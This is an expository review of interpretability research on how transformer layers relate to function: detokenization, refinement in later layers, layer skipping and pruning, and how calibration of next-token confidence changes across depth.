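# Do the later layers of transformers write confidence and other output signals? Layer depth and function in language models

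## Layers, the residual stream and three meanings of confidence

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes the incoming text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, which share the same design but each have their own trained weights. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, partly by finding out what the different layers do. Several studies report that layers from the middle of the stack onward write signals about the coming output, such as how confident the model will say it is. For instance, *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces inflated confidence statements mainly to middle and late layers.

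The claim raises two questions. The first is at which layers an observer can read the signal from the model's internal state. The second is which layers produce the signal and where the model later uses it. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a layer's output can contain information that a much earlier layer produced or that no later layer uses.

### What a layer does

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, the list has 2,560 entries. Each token position keeps its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer updates it in two steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update for the Llama and Qwen models they studied. If $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, then

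$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The attention part collects information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then transforms each position's vector separately. Over the whole layer this comes to

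$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l.$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U.$$

The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

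Since each layer only adds to the stream, $h_L$ equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. A layer "reads" by applying a linear projection to the stream and "writes" by adding its output back in. The stream itself does no processing. It has enough dimensions for layers to write into separate subspaces without disturbing one another, and whatever a layer has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do cancel what earlier layers wrote.

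Depth is hard to interpret because signals persist in the residual stream. If a confidence signal is readable at layer 30, layer 30 may have written it, or layer 12 may have written it and no later layer removed it. To find out which layer wrote it, a researcher has to look at what changes from one layer to the next, or alter a particular layer's output and see what happens to the behaviour.

### Why a signal needs a position as well as a layer

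Attention heads, the parallel units inside the attention part, copy information from one token's residual stream into another's. A signal can therefore stay at an early token for many layers before it reaches the token where the model produces its answer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes the residual stream as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Its experiments on Gemma-3-4B show how much the column matters.

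Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers Austin. Decoding the vectors into words gives *Texas* at two tokens, Dallas and the final one. Replacing *Texas* with *California* at the Dallas token in layer 21 changes the answer to Sacramento. In a larger set of two-step questions, swaps at the city token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The state or country could also be decoded at the final token, but the model did not use it there.

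Such edits also stop working after a certain layer. In a prompt asking about Russia, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the vector at the country's token with the one from a matching prompt about Japan. When they did this at any layer up to 21, the answer changed to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, it stayed Moscow, because later tokens had already received the information about the country. The claim that the model uses the country at layer 21 is therefore true of one token position and is little evidence about the others.

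### Three things called confidence

In this literature, "confidence" refers to at least three quantities, which can differ even for a single question. For example, a model asked for the capital of Kazakhstan might answer Almaty, which Astana replaced as capital in 1997. For simplicity, we treat each name as one token.

- Next-token confidence is the probability the model assigned to the token it chose. Say it gave Almaty 0.48 and Astana 0.41. Its next-token confidence is 0.48.
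- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Say it writes 95%.
- The correctness signal is information in the activations (the model's internal vectors) that predicts whether the answer is right. Say a classifier trained on the activations from other questions puts the chance that Almaty is right at 0.15.

The numbers are invented, but measured values diverge in much the same way. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens to predict the confidence that Gemma 3 27B stated. Together, the six measures accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence.

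The correctness signal can also differ from token probability. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models and trained a linear classifier to judge answers from the models' hidden states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier learned from answers already labelled right or wrong, an advantage the model did not have. Its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not whether the model's own computation uses it.

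*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and an internal measure across Qwen2.5 models. The internal measure came from a classifier trained to predict whether repeated answers to a question would disagree. This is related to the correctness signal but not identical to it, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

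Even one of the three quantities can vary with how it is measured. Ghosh and colleagues asked for stated confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as a choice among five verbal labels, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.126. The number format was nearly useless for separating questions, because 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or above. Token probability can also vary with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The answer's average probability score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

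Researchers who report a finding about "the confidence layers" therefore need to specify which kind of confidence they measured and what prompt they used. Evidence that late layers adjust next-token probabilities does not show that those layers compute the confidence percentage a model writes down.

### Measuring whether confidence is any good

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy: of all the answers given with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

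$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Take 20 answers in three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
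| High | 10 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The ECE is 0.20, nearly all of it from overconfidence in the top bin.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table got 11 of 20 answers right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had reported 55% confidence every time. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) makes the same point with a classifier that always predicts the most common class, and shows that ECE also depends on the number and width of the bins. Most studies therefore report another measure alongside it.

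AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0; lower is better. R-squared is the share of the variation in a quantity that a predictor accounts for. The 10% figure for Gemma above is an R-squared value.

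These measures can rank the same signals differently. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among repeated samples (0.037 versus 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 versus 0.147). After a calibration step, stated confidence mostly stayed close to the average success rate, which kept its ECE low even though it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Similarly, a layer that "improves calibration" may have changed the level of the model's confidence without making it more informative.

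### Relative depth

Layer numbers are not comparable between models with different numbers of layers, so researchers usually use relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, shifted the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B by intervening at layer 24 of 32, a relative depth of 0.75. Layer 25 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, has a relative depth of only 0.40.

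Some evidence supports comparing models this way. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper, independently trained one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. However, both models came from one family, and a good overall match does not guarantee that a particular signal appears at the same relative depth in both.

Even when depth is given in relative terms, the token position still has to be named. Kumaran and colleagues shifted the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B most effectively at layers 21–25 when they intervened on the newline just after the answer, and at layers 30–35 when they intervened on the colon just before the confidence rating. These ranges correspond to relative depths of 0.34 to 0.40 and 0.48 to 0.56, for the same behaviour in the same model. Both are also lower than "the later layers" would suggest.

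### The methods in brief

Five techniques supply most of the evidence on depth.

- The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.
- A linear probe is a simple linear model that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether an answer is right, from one layer's activations.
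- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the behaviour follows it.
- Ablation replaces a component's output with an average, or with its output from another run, to see what the model loses.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to push the behaviour one way.

The logit lens and probes read a model's activations without changing them, so they can show where a signal is readable. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes such evidence as correlational until someone intervenes. Patching, ablation and steering change the computation, so they can test where the model produces or uses the signal. Kumaran and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Gemma 3 27B. Their probes could recover stated confidence even at the token following the post-answer newline, where steering had no effect on the model's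 confidence rating.

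## What happens when layers are skipped, swapped or removed

The simplest way to find out what a layer contributes is to remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test. Deleting the first layer badly damaged the model's predictions, but deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Earlier work had found much the same in ResNets, image-recognition networks that also add each layer's output to a running total. Removing a layer from comparable networks without that running total badly damaged their performance.

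Finer measurements show a link between a layer's depth and its function, though a looser one than the phrase "the confidence layers" suggests. If a model predicts text almost as well without layer 20, that seems to count against any link, because the layer can hardly have an important job of its own.

### Deleting and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which are small open models with 12 to 48 layers. They either skipped a layer, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, or swapped it with its neighbour, running layer $l+1$ before layer $l$. They compared each altered model with the original on ordinary text, measuring how often the two agreed on the most likely next token and the KL divergence between their predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions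 are identical and grows as they become more different.

When layers were skipped or swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-choice accuracy without retraining. Most of the damage came from changing layers at the ends of the stack. Skipping or swapping the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model, spreading them almost at random over the vocabulary. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding step, so without it the rest of the network receives vectors unlike those it had in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models but not in GPT-2. Skipping or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than skipping.

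### The four stages

Changing a model's middle layers does less harm than changing its first or last layers. This difference led Lad and colleagues to propose that models process text in four stages. They looked for evidence in 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The first stage is detokenization. Tokenizers often cut words into pieces, and the early layers combine these pieces and other nearby tokens into representations of whole words and names. Early layers attend mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, and attention spreads further back with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

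Feature engineering comes next, in which the model computes properties such as what an ambiguous word means in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether words like "bank" had the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the same depths, the logit lens still gave next-token distributions with high entropy, with probability spread over many tokens, so the model had information about meaning but had not yet turned it into a prediction.

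From about the midpoint, entropy falls and the logit lens output moves towards the model's final answer. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling because many neurons each seem to contribute a little to the prediction. They classified neurons by multiplying each one's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the middle and are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85. To test the ensembling idea, they used 32 neurons of both kinds from GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single one, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction.

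In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLP outputs grow larger. This is residual sharpening, the removal of leftover features and unlikely candidates. Lad and colleagues also intervened by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores.

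The duplication test is more direct evidence that late layers affect next-token confidence, since neuron counts based on weights do not show what the neurons do on a given prompt. The final layers may do more than sharpen the prediction, however. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that on a reasoning task the final layers of most models spread the probability out again. Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries between their stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Their stages describe next-token prediction and do not show where stated confidence or a correctness signal arises.

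### How deep detokenization goes

Detokenization is the stage with the most precise causal evidence. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". They then used cosine similarity in the second-to-last layer to test whether the residual stream at the last piece came to resemble the stream for the whole word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

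Some splits work much better than others. In Llama 2 7B, "po" plus "or" produced a vector close to the one for "poor" (0.91), but "err" plus "or" did not recover "error" (0.48). Busigin and Pinter paired successful cases with failed ones and copied activations from the successful run into the failed run. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. When they shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

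The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6–30% of layers. How early they appeared depended on positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of tokens. Rotary encoding gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Learned absolute encoding adds a separate trained vector for each position, so the model has to compute distances from those vectors.

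| Model | Layers | Positional encoding | First layer that closes 80% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | Rotary | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Rotary | 2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | Rotary | 1 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24 | Learned absolute | 5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | Learned absolute | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned absolute | 7 |

Model size does not explain the difference. Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B have the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters, but Pythia finishes at layer 3 and OPT at layer 10. Pythia-410M, with about a seventeenth of the parameters, finishes at the same layer as Pythia-6.9B. Grouping the models by training data or tokenizer does not reproduce the split either. Busigin and Pinter suspect that models with learned absolute position encoding need extra layers to recover which token comes directly before which, but they have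 not tested this. Their method also requires a whole-word token for comparison, so it excludes the rare words and names that models most need to assemble from pieces.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of detokenization in GPT-2 without running the model. They split the first layer's attention scores into terms that depend on token identity, on position, or on both. The position terms favoured nearby tokens, and in some heads the identity terms favoured tokens that form a word together, such as "sap" before "iens". GPT-2 therefore begins detokenizing in its first layer, although in its larger versions most detokenization isn't complete until about layer 7.

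### What changes halfway up the stack

For the second half of the stack, the most detailed evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They first measured how much each layer changes the residual stream, by dividing the length of the layer's output by the length of the stream it adds to:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l \rVert_2}$$

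This relative contribution was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

The direction of the updates changed at the same point. When the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream is positive, the layer strengthens features already there. When it is negative, the layer erases some of them, and a value near zero suggests that it writes something new. The similarity was briefly positive near the start, negative for most of the first half, and then turned positive around the middle. The measure is crude, because if a layer erases one feature while writing another, it shows only the erasure. Still, the change was abrupt and appeared in every model tested.

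Csordás and colleagues then looked at how much layers depend on one another. They skipped layer $s$ by setting $\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s$, with bars marking the altered run, and measured how much the output of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l \rVert_2}$$

A value near zero means that layer $l$ adds almost the same vector with or without layer $s$. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers above it, but changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers matter for the current prediction, but they mostly do not build on each other's results.

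To test how layers affect future tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at every position up to a chosen point in the text and measured the change only at later positions. This time, skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens gave similar evidence, as its top predictions started to match the model's final ones at about the depth where layers stopped affecting future tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probability distribution for the next token.

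Most of these plots use ten examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They show the largest effect found, not the average, so the low values for late layers are unlikely to hide a big effect within those examples. But ten maths problems could easily miss computations that only other kinds of text require. The pattern held in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to collect information at each token separately, and the model began combining it across tokens only around layer 40.

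Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and estimated the turning point in three ways. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the cosine similarity turned positive at a relative depth of 0.75. The KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final output fell to half its maximum at 0.93, and the lens's top five tokens began to overlap with the final top five at 0.96. In larger models, the cosine estimate stayed at roughly the same relative depth, while the logit lens estimates came somewhat later. The depth at which refinement appears to start therefore depends on the measure as well as the model.

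### Whether harder problems use more layers

If models solved problems by building each step on the last, problems with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later computation:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score rises when later layers matter more. The researchers computed it on competition maths problems of increasing difficulty and on factual questions that required a growing number of steps, with 20 examples at each level, and it did not increase in either case. They also replaced the residual stream at single tokens with an uninformative average, to find the layer after which the model no longer needed each token. In arithmetic problems, the tokens of early and late steps all stopped mattering around the middle of the network. If the model had solved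 the steps in sequence, the tokens of later steps should have stayed important through more layers than those of earlier steps.

Hu and colleagues likewise saw no consistent increase from everyday commonsense questions to high-school competition maths, or in models that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Such models apparently gain extra steps by producing more tokens, each of which gets another pass through the same layers.

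Curth and colleagues argue that averaging over many answer tokens may hide a real effect. They gave models short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, followed by the sentence "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" to complete. The answer is always a single token, and finding it requires combining between two and ten relations. In all the models, which came from five open model families, the logit lens clearly showed words for relatives from about two-thirds of the way up. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task.

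Curth and colleagues' patching experiments also gave some support. As chains got longer, models generally spent more layers combining the information, partly by starting earlier. They call the evidence from pretrained models limited, but it was clearer in models they fine-tuned on the task, especially when the training did not try to preserve general language ability. So depth can depend on difficulty, but in ordinary pretrained models the effect is small enough that broad averages miss it.

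The match between Qwen layers at equal relative depth also suggests that the larger model spread the same process over more layers. Csordás and colleagues compared a 1.5B model of 28 layers with a 14B model of 48. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller one. They tested only this one pair, however. Deeper models still tend to perform better, and among 132 open models, depth predicted benchmark scores even after controlling for layer width.

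### Why depth and function become linked

All layers in a standard transformer have the same design, so differences between them must come from training and from their place in the stack. Three consequences of that place partly explain the pattern.

One difference between layers is their distance from the output. An early layer can influence the prediction directly, by adding to the sum that reaches the unembedding matrix, or indirectly, by changing what later layers do. The last layer can influence it only directly, so whatever it adds must already be in a form that the unembedding matrix turns into useful logits. This makes the last layer better suited to adjusting token probabilities than to building an intermediate result.

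Attention also limits how later tokens can use a layer's output. At layer $l$, a token can read earlier tokens' residual streams only as they were on entering that layer, when they contained only the output of shallower layers. If layer 30 computes something at the end of an answer, later tokens can use it only from layer 31 onward. They can use what the last layer adds there only through the token that the model produces. Information that later tokens need is therefore more useful when the model computes it early, which fits the finding that skipping late layers hardly affects future tokens.

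This constraint affects two kinds of confidence differently. Next-token confidence concerns the current position, so the last layers can still change it. Stated confidence in an answer often depends on information from the answer's tokens, which has to reach the position where the model writes its rating. Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in Gemma 3 27B, where steering just after the answer worked best at shallower layers than steering just before the rating did.

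The third consequence concerns the length of the residual stream. The models in these studies are mostly "pre-norm": they normalize the input to each attention and MLP part but not the stream itself. At the start of training, all layers add vectors of about the same length, while the stream keeps growing. If each layer added a vector of length $c$ in an unrelated direction, the stream would have a length of about $c\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers, and a layer's relative contribution would shrink as $1/\sqrt{l}$. Layer 64 would have half the relative effect of layer 16. Training can offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but as Csordás and colleagues point out, most models are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

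Growth of this kind would produce a gradual decline, but the contributions of Llama's layers stay steady for half the network and then suddenly drop, so the model must also have learned to divide the work among its layers. The attention constraint cannot fully explain the pattern either. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. Some predict the amino acids in order, while others fill in masked ones and do not depend on a left-to-right order. In both kinds, a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation and the rest made small refinements.

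### Models that reuse their layers

Models that share weights across depth help distinguish between these explanations. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token, so the same weights operate early and late in the computation. According to *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026), most looped language models place the repeating block between a "prelude" and a "coda", which are sets of ordinary layers that run once.

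In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared four looped models with ordinary ones. They measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens, and used probes and the logit lens to see when answers became readable. In general, the stages of processing repeated within every loop rather than stretching over the whole computation, with each layer settling into its own part of the cycle.

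The pattern of stages depended on how the model was built. A pretrained Llama converted by looping its middle layers kept the first and last stages in the prelude and coda, and repeated only the middle stages. Ouro, which has no prelude and was trained to loop from the start, went through a cycle much like Llama's full sequence on each loop. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with a single pass. Huginn matched no known ordinary model, possibly because it normalizes the residual stream at every layer.

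Ouro shows that a layer's place in the overall count is not enough to determine its role. The end of the model's first loop comes early in the computation but resembles a late stage. A layer's role in Ouro depends on its place in the sequence of operations the model has learned. However, the evidence for this resemblance comes largely from how widely the layers spread their attention, and two layers can spread it equally widely while extracting different information.

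A repeated block also does different work on different passes. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes a model that runs its block four times, and a version whose block was improved by further training. Using the improved weights only on passes 2–4 recovered 97% of the full gain on GSM8K. Using them only on the first pass corrected 39 of the 1,319 answers and made 38 others wrong, a net gain of one. The fully improved model uses the same weights on every pass, so the difference must come from the block's input.

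Csordás and colleagues used a different shared-weight design, MoEUT, to study why pretrained models seem to use a fixed depth. They trained small MoEUT models and standard transformers from scratch on arithmetic. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer and varied that depth more between problems. But the standard models also used more depth for later steps, unlike the large pretrained models. Both designs did this more when trained only on the answers, not on the unpredictable wording of the questions. The fixed depth of large models may therefore come as much from training on general text as from the architecture. Csordás and colleagues judged these differences by eye from four examples, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

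### Robustness, pruning and the exception for mathematics

The robustness to swapping supports a serious objection to the idea that layers specialize. If two neighbouring layers can be swapped with little effect on performance, neither can depend much on its exact position, and specialization seems weak. This conclusion is fair for neighbours in the middle of the stack, so any claim that a behaviour belongs to layer 17 and not to layer 18 is doubtful unless an experiment compared the two.

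The small effect of swapping adjacent layers is less damaging to the idea of broad stages. In a 32-layer model, a swap moves each layer by about 3% of the depth, usually within the same stage, and Lad and colleagues did not move layers from one end of the model to the other. A small loss in performance after removing a layer does not show that the layer did nothing, since later layers can partly make up for it. Agreement on the next token of ordinary text is also an easy test, because many tokens are predictable from a few words of context.

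Pruning, in which engineers permanently remove layers so that a model needs less computation to run, is a harder test. Csordás and colleagues recount that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a network's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but that this harmed its mathematics. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examined that exception in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on answers from the intact model. The pruned model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks, but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out solutions, code or summaries.

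Retraining every weight on GSM8K's own training questions did not close the gap:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy after pruning | Best accuracy after retraining | Accuracy of the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 11.3% | 46.1% |

These experiments used limited data and computing power, so more training might still help. But Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further fine-tuning, it kept only about half of the original performance on GSM8K.

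Shrestha and colleagues tested whether removing layers hurts maths only because errors build up over long solutions. They removed single layers and scored only the first token of the model's answers to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in the score, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that, in the same model, multiple-choice maths was sensitive to removals across more of the network than a commonsense test was.

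The finding that maths needs particular layers is compatible with the finding that harder maths does not use deeper ones. A model may use much the same mechanisms for easy and hard arithmetic problems, and so fail on both when part of those mechanisms is removed.

The sensitive layers also differed between models. In Qwen, removing deeper layers caused the arithmetic failures, and removing layer 23 of 28 sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in code. In Mistral, removing layer 24 left the benchmark scores intact, but the model kept generating unnecessary text after it had given a valid answer.

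## Next-token confidence read from intermediate layers and changed by the last ones

Skipping a layer shows how much the output depends on it, but not how confident the model was at that depth. To measure confidence at each layer, researchers turn the residual stream there into a prediction and compare its probabilities with the share of correct answers. On English multiple-choice questions, the last few layers bring overconfident predictions closer to the model's accuracy, but in many other languages they make calibration worse.

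### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It takes the residual stream $h_l$ at the position where the answer will appear and puts it through the model's usual output steps, which are normalization, unembedding and softmax:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\bigl(\text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U\bigr).$$

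On a multiple-choice question, the layer's answer is the letter from A to D with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

The lens can miss information that an intermediate layer has already computed. It applies $W_U$ to the intermediate vector, which is a partial sum of the final one because layers only add to the stream. But training rewards only the final prediction, so an early layer can store information along any direction that later layers can read, even if $W_U$ doesn't turn that direction into useful logits. Suppose layer 15 computes that the answer is B and stores this along a direction that $W_U$ ignores, and layer 24 reads it and raises the logit for B. The lens will show B only from layer 24, nine layers after the model computed it. When lens accuracy rises late, as it did for Csordás and colleagues, the model may have found the answer earlier and converted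 it into output vocabulary only in the later layers.

Confidence is even easier to misread than the top token. The top token depends only on which logit is largest, but its probability also depends on the scale of the logits, so doubling them all raises that probability without changing the token. The final normalization's weights were learned for the last layer's vectors, and training doesn't ensure that they produce logits of a sensible size at layer 20.

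The tuned lens addresses the mismatch by training a small translation step for each layer:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\bigl(\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W_U\bigr).$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final output. The trained lens can recover information that an early layer holds in different coordinates from the final layer.

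The tuned lens can hide miscalibration in intermediate layers, because a map trained to match the final distribution also learns the final level of confidence. If layer 28 looked overconfident through the logit lens, its trained map could shrink the logits and remove the overconfidence from the measurement. The logit lens makes no such adjustment, but its readings may partly reflect the mismatch in coordinates between intermediate and final layers. The studies that follow read layers with the model's own unembedding matrix and no trained translation, so their intermediate confidence values are best used to compare neighbouring layers.

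### A correction phase in the last layers

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to four open models, each with 32 layers numbered 0 to 31. They studied Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in the most detail, mainly on MMLU. At every layer they measured accuracy, ECE and the maximum calibration error (MCE), the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

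In Phi-2, accuracy stays near 25%, the chance level for four options, through the first two-thirds of the stack. It rises from layer 22 and levels off by about layer 26. Calibration error keeps climbing until about layer 28, because confidence has outrun accuracy. Over the last three layers the error falls, while accuracy hardly changes. Joshi and colleagues call this the confidence correction phase, and they saw a similar sequence in the other three models:

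| Model | Layers where accuracy rises and levels off | Layers where calibration error rises | Layers where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15–17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24–27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

Accuracy levels off as early as layer 17 in one model and as late as layer 27 in another, but the error starts to fall at about layer 28 in all four. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy is stable for about eight layers before the overconfidence appears. The timing of the correction therefore seems to depend much more on how close a layer is to the output than on when accuracy levels off. Because every model has 32 layers, the results cannot show whether the correction starts at a relative depth of about 0.9 or a fixed three or four layers from the end. The correction fits what Curth and colleagues saw on their family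 stories, where the final layers of most models spread the probability out again.

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that would produce the correction. Writing $A_i$ for the stream after layer $i$, they took what each of Phi-2's last three layers adds, scaled each addition to length 1 and averaged the three:

$$\hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(c_{29} + c_{30} + c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1} \rVert}$$

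They added a small multiple of this "calibration direction" to the stream while the model was running:

$$A_i' = A_i + \eta\,\hat{c}, \qquad \eta > 0$$

Adding this direction in the upper layers of Phi-2 lowered both expected and maximum calibration error (ECE and MCE) without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also improved calibration on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Joshi and colleagues show these reductions only in graphs, so their exact size is unclear.

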